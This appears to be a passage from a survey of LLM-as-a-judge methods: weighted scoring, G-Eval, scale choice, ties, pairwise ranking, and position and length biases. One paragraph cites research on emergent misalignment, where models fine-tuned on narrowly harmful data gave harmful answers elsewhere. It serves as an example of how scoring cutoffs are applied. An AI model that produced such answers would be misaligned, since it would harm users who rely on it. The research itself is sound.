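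Some edits change the results more than others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared prompts, scales and ten reasoning models. When the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked answers to 600 questions as right or wrong, detailed prompts made them 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy rarely changed, because a stricter evaluator accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones. A researcher who validated a prompt by its accuracy alone could therefore miss the shift in leniency.

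Switching models had a large effect, but the three Claude models agreed closely on the security reports. This is probably because they came from one developer and answered very specific questions.

Validation on one kind of text doesn't always hold for another, either. Asgari and colleagues cite experiments by Ding and colleagues in which rubric edits that kept the same criterion and passed the usual validation still shifted the evaluator's preferences by up to 27.9% on other material. Rewording can also affect whether the model answers. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one model refused to judge a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another answered every item under the same prompts. Models are most likely to refuse sensitive questions, such as medical ones, so the remaining ratings are not a fair sample. A program that records refusals as formatting errors would hide this problem.

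How much extra work this creates depends on the edit. Suppose a team has three annotators each rate the same 100 answers for politeness. If the team rewords its definition of politeness without changing the meaning, it can rerun the model on those answers and compare the new scores with the 300 existing ratings, which takes little work. If it wants to measure helpfulness instead, it needs 300 new ratings. The model will produce helpfulness scores within minutes, but the team won't know whether to trust those scores until the annotators have finished.

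## Numeric scores

BLEU always gives the same text the same score. A language model that gives the library notice summary a 3 might give it a 4 the next time if it samples its tokens at random, if someone edits the prompt, or if the developer updates the model. But the researcher doesn't need a reference, and the rubric defines a 3 as a summary that misses one important fact. A BLEU score of 0.76 has no such definition, and a researcher can only compare it with other BLEU scores for the same kind of text.

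### Turning probabilities into a score

Suppose a prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100, and the model gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%. If the model always picks the most likely token, every reply is 30. If it samples, about six replies in ten are 30 and the rest are 40. Averaging several sampled replies reduces this variation, and the average of 20 is usually within two points of the probability-weighted mean, 34.

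A researcher can also skip the sampling and weight each possible score by its probability. If the possible scores are $s_1$ to $s_n$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

which here gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. GPTScore also uses probabilities, but those of the words in the rated text rather than those of the possible scores.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, can separate texts that have the same most likely score. Suppose the model gives one text a 30 with probability 100%, and another a 30 with probability 90% and a 20 with probability 10%. The weighted scores are 30 and 29, whereas a researcher who used only the most likely score would record a tie. But weighting also hides how spread out the probabilities were. A text with equal probabilities of 0 and 100 gets a 50, and so does a text given a 50 with probability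 100%.

The formula assumes that the probabilities of the scores add up to 1, but some of the probability can go to other tokens, such as a word that begins a sentence. If a tenth of the probability does, the weighted sum in the example falls from 34 to 30.6. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out this flaw and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Researchers also need access to the probabilities, but one commercial service mentioned in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

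Weighted scores usually match human preferences better than the most likely score does. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. In one setup, the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and accuracy was the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with ties counted as half right. On one collection of pairs, weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. Across all the models, prompts and datasets tested, weighting did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) reports that weighted scores for climate disclosures also separated companies on an "A-List" from other companies better than single scores did.

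Asking for a short explanation before the score can cancel this advantage. After writing its explanation, GPT-4o put most of the probability on one score, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The explanation hardly affected GPT-4o's accuracy with weighted scores, but Llama's fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. For the same reason, weighting probably adds little for models that reason at length before answering, though the experiment didn't include any.

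Recent safety research also uses weighted scores. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that had trained on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and Saxena weighted the scores by probability, as earlier papers on the subject had. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With a cutoff like this, the result can depend on whether the score is weighted or sampled. If a coherent answer has a 60% probability of scoring 20 for alignment and a 40% probability of scoring 40, its weighted score is 28, so it always counts as misaligned. A single sampled score would put it above the cutoff 40% of the time.

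### G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known evaluator that uses weighted scores. The researcher describes the task and a criterion in a prompt. For the coherence of news summaries, the researcher writes that a summary should build into an organised whole and sets a scale from 1 to 5. The model then writes its own evaluation steps: find the main points of the article, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and give a score. The researcher adds these steps to the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form that ends with "Coherence:". The model fills in the form, and a program calculates the weighted score. In the paper's illustration, a summary of a football story gets 2.59.

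Liu and colleagues call the steps in G-Eval a chain of thought, a term that usually means reasoning about the case at hand. But these steps are general instructions that stay the same for every summary, and the form has room only for scores. When the task is to judge how engaging a chatbot's reply is, one step requires a brief explanation, even though the form has no place for it.

The researchers used text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5, and GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't report probabilities at the time, so they collected 20 replies per summary and used the share of replies with each score in place of the probabilities. This is the same as averaging the 20 scores.

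The G-Eval paper tested its evaluator on SummEval, which has 16 computer-written summaries of each article. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely an evaluator's ranking of an article's summaries matched the human ranking, averaged across articles. UniEval is a trained metric that evaluates text by answering questions about it. "Consistency" means that the summary agrees with the facts in the article.

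| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (single words) | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5, no probabilities | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 0.347 |
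| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.536 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4, no probabilities | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.519 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4, no steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.520 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4, no description | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The last column is the mean of the other four. For the G-Eval rows, it differs from the averages Liu and colleagues printed, most noticeably for the full GPT-4 version, where the mean is 0.536 but they printed 0.514. The difference affects one conclusion, about the last row, where the prompt only asked GPT-4 to score the summary on a named criterion, with no task description, definition or steps. The printed average for this version is 0.479, just above UniEval's 0.474, but the mean of its columns is just below UniEval's.

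ROUGE and BERTScore did much worse than the other methods, especially on consistency and fluency. UniEval, which runs on a far smaller model than GPT-4, beat the GPT-3.5 version of G-Eval on every criterion and came very close to the GPT-4 version on coherence. GPTScore averaged 0.417, slightly more than G-Eval when both used text-davinci-003. So most of G-Eval's success came from GPT-4 rather than from the form or the self-written steps.

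The steps and the weighting each added less than 0.02 to GPT-4's mean correlation, although the weighting added 0.06 to GPT-3.5's. Removing the whole description lowered the correlation by 0.07. Murugadoss and colleagues found a smaller effect, with a full rubric adding almost nothing over the criterion's name alone, but they averaged over eight datasets.

In a test on chatbot replies, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.588 with human ratings, compared with 0.417 for UniEval, and G-Eval with GPT-3.5 did almost as well as with GPT-4. In a test on the factual consistency of summaries, G-Eval's correlation was 0.611 with GPT-4 but only 0.461 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.575 for UniEval.

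### Clustering and ties

Liu and colleagues introduced weighting because the models' scores clustered. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model might give most texts a 3, and it usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models have their own scoring tendencies, including a preference for 4, which usually persisted when the rubric was reordered. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes a tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale. This could be dangerous in clinical screening, where the extreme scores matter most.

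A longer scale helps less than its length suggests. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score 15,406 chatbot answers, always taking the most likely reply. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. To measure how many levels a scale really provides, the researchers used

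$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of answers that get score *i*. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen answers tie. If a model uses five scores equally often, *L* is 5. If it gives 80% of answers a 4 and 5% each of the other scores, *L* is only about 1.5. In the experiment, *L* was between 3.3 and 4.2 for the scale from 1 to 5, and between 7.0 and 9.9 for the scale from 0 to 100. The longer scale has about 20 times as many scores but provided only two to three times as many useful levels.

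Ties matter when someone wants to pick the best answer, because a program has to choose at random among answers that share the top score. Each question had about four answers. On the scale from 1 to 5, at least two of them tied for the top score on 60% to 66% of questions. On the scale from 0 to 100, this happened on 40% to 47%.

Some correlations make ties look harmless. The usual version of Kendall's tau for data with ties, tau-b, is

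$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

where *C* and *D* are the numbers of pairs in the same and in the opposite order, *N* is the number of all pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs that each rater ties. Suppose people rank three answers A, B, C, and a model gives A and B a 4 and C a 2. The model has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and tied the other. Plain tau, which divides by all pairs, is 2/3, or 0.67, while tau-b is 2/√6, or 0.82. Yet a program that picks the top answer by the model's scores will choose B half the time.

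Removing token probabilities from G-Eval's scoring lowered GPT-4's mean Spearman correlation but raised its mean Kendall's tau from 0.443 to 0.462. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to ties, which is probably right, and warn that it doesn't mean better evaluation.

Weighting removes most ties, often in favour of the better answer. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used most likely scores on a nine-point scale, both answers got the same score in 35% of pairs with Llama 3.1 8B and 17% with GPT-4o. The weighted scores were higher for the better answer in 69% of Llama's tied pairs and 72% of GPT-4o's. Switching to a 99-point scale without weighting didn't reduce GPT-4o's ties, which made up 20% of pairs.

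*TrustJudge* combines weighting with a longer scale to reduce conflicts between a model's scores and its choices between two answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Part of this drop comes from how conflicts are defined. Two answers with equal scores count as a conflict whenever the model prefers one of them in a direct comparison, so a method that produces fewer ties leaves fewer pairs that can conflict in this way.

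### Choosing a scale

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's scores stay equivalent when the scale changes, so that an answer given 4 out of 5 would also get 80 out of 100. GPT-5-mini scored its own answers to six sets of problems on 13 scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. On average, 14.2% of the scores on the other scales differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale.

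That average includes some scales unlikely to be used in practice, such as 0.74 to 1.48, which gave 24.0%. For the ordinary scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, the paper's counts give 9.6% and 10.7%. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the shorter scale can't produce differences this large, but chance may explain some of them. In a separate part of the study, the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 produced noticeably less disagreement than it did in the main results.

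The scale also affected average scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 97.4% of the maximum score on the 0–5 scale and 93.3% on the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. A researcher who compared two chatbots on different scales could easily mistake this gap for a difference in quality. An average of 97.4% also leaves little room for a better chatbot to score higher.

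Which scale brings models closest to people? Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which takes into account the scores themselves as well as their order. For *n* items and *k* raters, it is

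$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_I - M_E}{M_I + (k-1)M_E + \frac{k}{n}(M_R - M_E)}$$

where $M_I$, $M_R$ and $M_E$ measure how much the scores vary between items, between raters, and for neither reason. If one rater gives three texts 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC is only 0.33.

The ICC between the average student and the average model was 0.853 for scores up to 5, 0.805 for scores up to 10 and 0.840 for scores up to 100. Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. With scores up to 5, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing but only 0.582 for the SummEval summaries. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, scores up to 10 gave the highest agreement. Each task had only 25 items, so these results are weak evidence for any particular scale, but they are a good reason not to trust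 a single agreement figure for a mixture of tasks.

### No common zero point

Two models can use the same scale and rubric but differ in strictness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reported that the evaluator Luna scored 1.04 levels below the average human rating, while Decider Score was only 0.16 below. A 3 from Luna therefore meant roughly what a 4 meant to people. If a team switches from one of these evaluators to the other, its scores will jump even though the texts haven't changed.

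Shifting all of a model's scores by a constant doesn't fully correct their bias. When the evaluators scored student essays, all of them were stricter with better essays. Gemini's scores were 0.59 levels too low for the weakest group and 1.09 too low for the strongest, so adding the same amount to every score would still score the weak essays too high or the strong ones too low. To correct the scores properly, a team needs human ratings from the whole range of quality.

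A model that rates one text at a time also cannot get used to the scale over several texts, as Karpinska's teachers did. *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two texts that people rate 2.2 and 1.8. A model that reads them separately may give both a 2, because each is close to the description of a 2. If it reads them together, it can notice that one is better.

In BatchEval, GPT-4 rates ten texts in one prompt, first commenting on all of them and then scoring them, with decimals allowed. This happens five times, and after each round a program forms new groups that mix texts with high and low scores. For chatbot replies, BatchEval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.759 with human ratings, compared with 0.641 for G-Eval. Each reply also cost slightly less to rate because the replies shared a prompt.

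The disadvantage is that a text's score now depends on the texts scored alongside it. When the researchers grouped texts of similar quality, the correlation fell to 0.656, probably because the model spread out the scores within each group even when its texts were all good or all bad. Groups of mixed quality reduce this problem, but a company that scores messages one by one as they arrive would have to add older messages for comparison.

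### Where formulas and trained metrics still compete

How closely a metric matches human ratings depends partly on how people rated the texts. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT on RealSumm, a set of news summaries. Annotators had rated each summary by counting how many facts from a reference summary it mentioned. ROUGE, which counts words shared with the reference, had a Spearman correlation of 0.498 with these ratings. ChatGPT reached only 0.195, even with the reference in its prompt.

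ChatGPT did badly here partly because its prompt asked for a general quality score, whereas the annotators had followed a counting procedure. Describing that procedure in the prompt might have produced a much better result. But ROUGE is cheaper and already works fairly well for a researcher who only wants to know how much of a reference a summary covers.

The older metrics sometimes do better even when human ratings aren't based on references. Annotators rated another set of summaries, NewsRoom, directly, yet BARTScore, which scores a text by its probability under a small language model, averaged 0.650 and ChatGPT 0.504 at best. ChatGPT did better on short stories, where a reference is of little use. It reached 0.507, while ROUGE was at 0.014 and BARTScore was below zero.

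A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on the range of quality in the test. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert ratings of translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. On a text where the translations ranged from excellent to terrible, BERTScore correlated with the expert ratings at 0.85. On a text where nearly all the translations were good, no metric correlated significantly. A few terrible translations can make almost any metric, or an LLM evaluator, look accurate.

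*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole machine translation systems, but that standard reference-based metrics did better on individual segments (sentences or short passages). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that these metrics included some based on surface similarity.

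*North Small Translate* (2026), from the language-model developer Cohere, reports a test on 24,000 translated segments in ten languages, in which LLM evaluators beat both BLEU and xCOMET, a trained metric. Cohere presents this as confirmation of the WMT25 results, but it contradicts the WMT25 results for individual segments. The two tests used different texts and languages, and Lavie and colleagues say that evaluators of every kind struggled to perform consistently across languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which combined several trained metrics with LLM evaluators, still lists the trained metrics' trouble with languages that have little data, such as Bhojpuri and Maasai, as a limitation.

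Some trained metrics are now built on large language models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's MetricX-25, a version of Gemma 3 trained on human translation scores from 2015 to 2023. It outputs a number directly, so there is no text reply to parse incorrectly.

Outside translation, the results are mixed. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2025) compared LLM evaluators with the best existing metric for each of five tasks. The table shows Kendall's tau with human feedback.

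| Task | Best existing metric | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.294 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.334 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.272 |
| Code completion | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.276 |

The existing metrics had an advantage because the researchers tested up to 48 of them on separate human ratings and kept the best, while the LLM evaluators received only the original annotators' instructions. Even so, neither kind was better in every case. On code completion, where the feedback was whether programmers accepted a suggestion, neither worked well.

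Ryan and colleagues combined existing metrics with new LLM evaluators, using fewer than 100 human ratings to choose the weights. With Qwen3-32B, the combination had the highest average correlation on all five tasks, including 0.382 for product descriptions.

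## Comparisons between two answers

Two summaries of the library notice might both score a 4 even though one is slightly clearer. To find out which is better, a researcher can put both in one prompt and ask the model to choose. The model's reply, called a pairwise verdict, is A, B or a tie.

Zheng and colleagues used a pairwise comparison prompt for MT-Bench. It contains a user's question and answers from two chatbots, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The model has to choose the assistant that followed the instructions and answered the question better, considering qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. It briefly explains its choice, then gives its verdict as A, B or C, where C means a tie.

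Comparing two answers can reveal differences smaller than one step on a rating scale. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had human annotators score two chatbot answers on a five-point scale and then say which was better, with no option to call them equal. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In translation research, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a 2007 finding that people who ranked translations agreed better with one another and with themselves than people who scored them.

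Language models don't always agree better with people when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), the two methods agreed with people about equally well. Many models gave every reply the same score, so their scores made every pair a tie. But Qwen 2.5 72B varied its scores for coherence, and these agreed with people better than its direct comparisons did, with a kappa of 0.353 compared with 0.245.

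Traditional metrics can compare two texts only by scoring each one separately and subtracting. BLEU gives "the cat sat on the hat" 0.76 and "the cat sat on" 0.61, so the first scores 0.15 higher. The calculation doesn't weigh a wrong word in one candidate against missing words in the other. But the result is the same whichever candidate comes first, and the scores always produce a consistent ranking. One exception among trained metrics is *MT-Ranker* (2024), which takes two translations together and predicts which is better.

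### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest way to rank systems is by win rate, the share of comparisons that each one wins. This works well if all of them face the same opponents, but it can mislead if they don't. Suppose an evaluator compares three invented chatbots:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 100 | Ash wins 60, Birch wins 40 |
| Birch and Cedar | 300 | Birch wins 270, Cedar wins 30 |

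Birch wins 310 of its 400 comparisons, or 77.5%, and Ash wins 60% of its comparisons, even though Ash usually beats Birch. Birch has the higher win rate because most of its comparisons were against Cedar, which is weak.

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, takes the opponents into account. It gives each system *i* a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

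Only the gaps between strengths matter, so Cedar's can be set to 0. Birch beats Cedar 9 times for every loss, so its strength is ln 9, or 2.20. Ash beats Birch 1.5 times for every loss, so its strength is ln(1.5 × 9), or 2.60. Ash now ranks first, and the model predicts that it would beat Cedar 93% of the time, although the two were never compared directly.

If Ash then wins only 80 of 100 comparisons with Cedar, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly. The researcher chooses the strengths that make the results as a whole most probable. These are 2.00 for Ash and 1.93 for Birch, so Ash's predicted win rate against Birch is now only 52%. Leaderboards often convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Many reward models are trained using the same formula, with the reward for an answer in place of a chatbot's strength.

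Comparing every system with every other one quickly takes a lot of work as systems are added, because *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three chatbots form 3 pairs, while 20 form 190. On 80 questions, 20 chatbots would need 15,200 comparisons but only 1,600 separate scores. Human evaluation has the same problem. In 2017, the annual WMT translation competition stopped having people rank translations and had them score each one separately instead. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes it as an important advantage of scoring that annotation work grows more slowly with the number of systems.

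Using one fixed baseline for all systems requires fewer comparisons than testing every pair. Another option, proposed by Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, is a tournament that compares a new chatbot with opponents close to its estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, the chatbot needs about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the ranking matches people's preferences almost as well as the ranking from a full tournament.

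### Position bias

A model may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found this position bias in GPT-4 when they had it compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers in both orders. Two other models did worse on the same test.

| Evaluator | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
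| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining replies had the wrong format. The prompt told the models to avoid position bias, but this evidently didn't prevent it. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the assistants' names rather than their positions, and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed them.

This test was deliberately hard because the answers were so similar that even people might struggle to choose between them. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86% for maths and coding questions but only 36% for the humanities, although Zheng and colleagues warn that the confident verdicts on maths were often wrong.

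Larger models also did better in other early tests. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that when the order of the two answers was swapped, the largest of three PaLM 2 models chose the same position again in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%.

Some newer models show almost no position bias, but size and recency don't guarantee this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 evaluators, including several released in early 2026. The researchers presented each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of one position was from 50%. It was 0.2 percentage points away for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which otherwise repeated its verdicts almost every time. GPT-5.4 had a larger bias than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (8.3 against 1.3). The models' built-in reasoning was switched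 off, so the results might differ with it on.

This measure can miss order effects that cancel out. A model that always chose the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half would score a perfect 0, although the order decided every verdict. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often the verdict changed when the answers were swapped. For the 16 evaluators they tested this way, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder set.

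A model's bias can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points in the audit, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that on the SummEval news summaries it chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight evaluators compared chatbot answers containing advertising, and an average of 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap. But the evaluator in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, was over 90% consistent. A team therefore has to run the swap on its own texts rather than rely on a published figure for its model.

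The human annotators in *PARIKSHA* were also over 90% consistent. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This could be position bias, or the second answers may have been better. They also got the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% against 33.9%).

### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues count any disagreement as a tie. For large tests, they also suggest running each comparison once with the answers in random order, which halves the number of runs.

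The two methods have different effects. Suppose an evaluator picks the first answer in 30% of comparisons regardless of quality, and prefers chatbot A to chatbot B in 70% of the rest.

| Method | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Random order | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 49% | 21% | 30% |

Always putting A first exaggerates its lead. Randomizing the order favors neither chatbot but makes them look more alike than they are. Judging each pair in both orders recovers the true ratio of 70 to 30 among the pairs with a winner, but it requires twice as many judgments and leaves 30% of pairs undecided. Real evaluators don't fit this example exactly, because position bias affects close pairs most. With a model as biased as Claude-v1 was in 2023, at least three quarters of the close pairs would end as ties.

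When a model's verdict changes with the order of the two answers, researchers treat the disagreement differently depending on their purpose. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts it as an error, because one answer in each pair is objectively correct and an evaluator whose choice changes with the order is probably guessing. Xu and colleagues instead average the probabilities from the two orders. If the model gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when A comes second, the result is 60%.

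Judging every pair twice may be avoidable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests swapping the order of only a few near-ties, where the bias is strongest, to check whether the bias matters. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations during one comparison to predict whether the verdict would change after a swap. It beat predictions made without the activations for all four evaluators tested, but commercial services rarely give the access to activations that it needs.

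Judging both orders doesn't remove random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 closely matched pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. The order varied between trials, so position bias may have caused some of this variation. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

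### Length bias

Models can also favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded version before the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten with each point made twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

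Length bias can distort a whole leaderboard. Xu and colleagues compared how 20 chatbots ranked on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4-Turbo to compare chatbots' answers with a baseline, while Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.814, and it rose to 0.950 when AlpacaEval corrected for length. The correction probably looks a little better than it should, because this version of the Chatbot Arena ranking was also adjusted for style.

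By 2026 length bias seemed much smaller. Norman and colleagues found that the difference in length between two answers barely predicted the verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for each of their 21 evaluators.

That is encouraging, but the audit and the padded lists measure different things, because a correlation over ordinary answers doesn't hold quality constant. An evaluator could favor padded answers and still show little correlation overall if, for instance, it also marked down long answers that rambled. A correlation so close to zero is slightly surprising, since longer answers are often more complete and even an unbiased evaluator might prefer them somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and warn against concluding that length bias is solved.

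Tan and colleagues argue that on difficult questions, human raters may also choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible because they can't tell which one is correct. A model that matched these raters perfectly would make the same mistakes.

### Cycles

An evaluator that prefers answer A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, its verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking fits all three. Scoring each answer separately can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

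Xu and colleagues tested for such contradictions by having two models compare three chatbots' answers to the same instructions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were contradictory on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were contradictory on 21% to 23%, regardless of the difference in quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found cycles in 7.6% of cases with Llama 3 70B and 10.8% with the 8B version. When the trained metric MT-Ranker compared translation systems, fewer than 1% of triples were contradictory for every language pair.

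Position bias explains many of the cycles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, over 96% of instructions had at least one comparison in which the winner depended on the order of the answers. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model judges different pairs by different criteria. It might pick A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for detail. Asking the model to reason first reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

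Averaging over many instructions hides most of the contradictions. Among the 20 chatbots, no three formed a cycle in their overall win rates. The choice of baseline still affected the rankings. When each chatbot in turn served as the baseline, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Comparing all the chatbots with one another and fitting a Bradley-Terry model required many more comparisons, but raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.821 to 0.863. That puts about four more of the 190 pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena.

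Majority votes among human annotators can form cycles too, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a model is trained or tested on majority votes, its correct judgments could therefore form a cycle as well.

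### Surface features

Comparisons draw attention to small differences, which helps only if those differences matter. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant differences influence comparisons more than scores. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in about 9% of cases when the answers were scored separately. To limit position bias, the researchers combined verdicts from both orders. The results were similar for all four evaluators, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

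These figures may overstate the problem, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a more confident answer may really be better. The test also unfairly favors scores over comparisons, since scores too coarse to register small changes will fail to reflect improvements as well as distractions.

A second experiment addressed both objections. The researchers used instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and asked the evaluators to judge only whether the answers followed them. When two answers followed all the instructions, their scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. The researchers then rewrote answers that broke some instructions to sound more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. Scores remained about as accurate as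 before, so the evaluators could evidently detect the differences that mattered when scoring.

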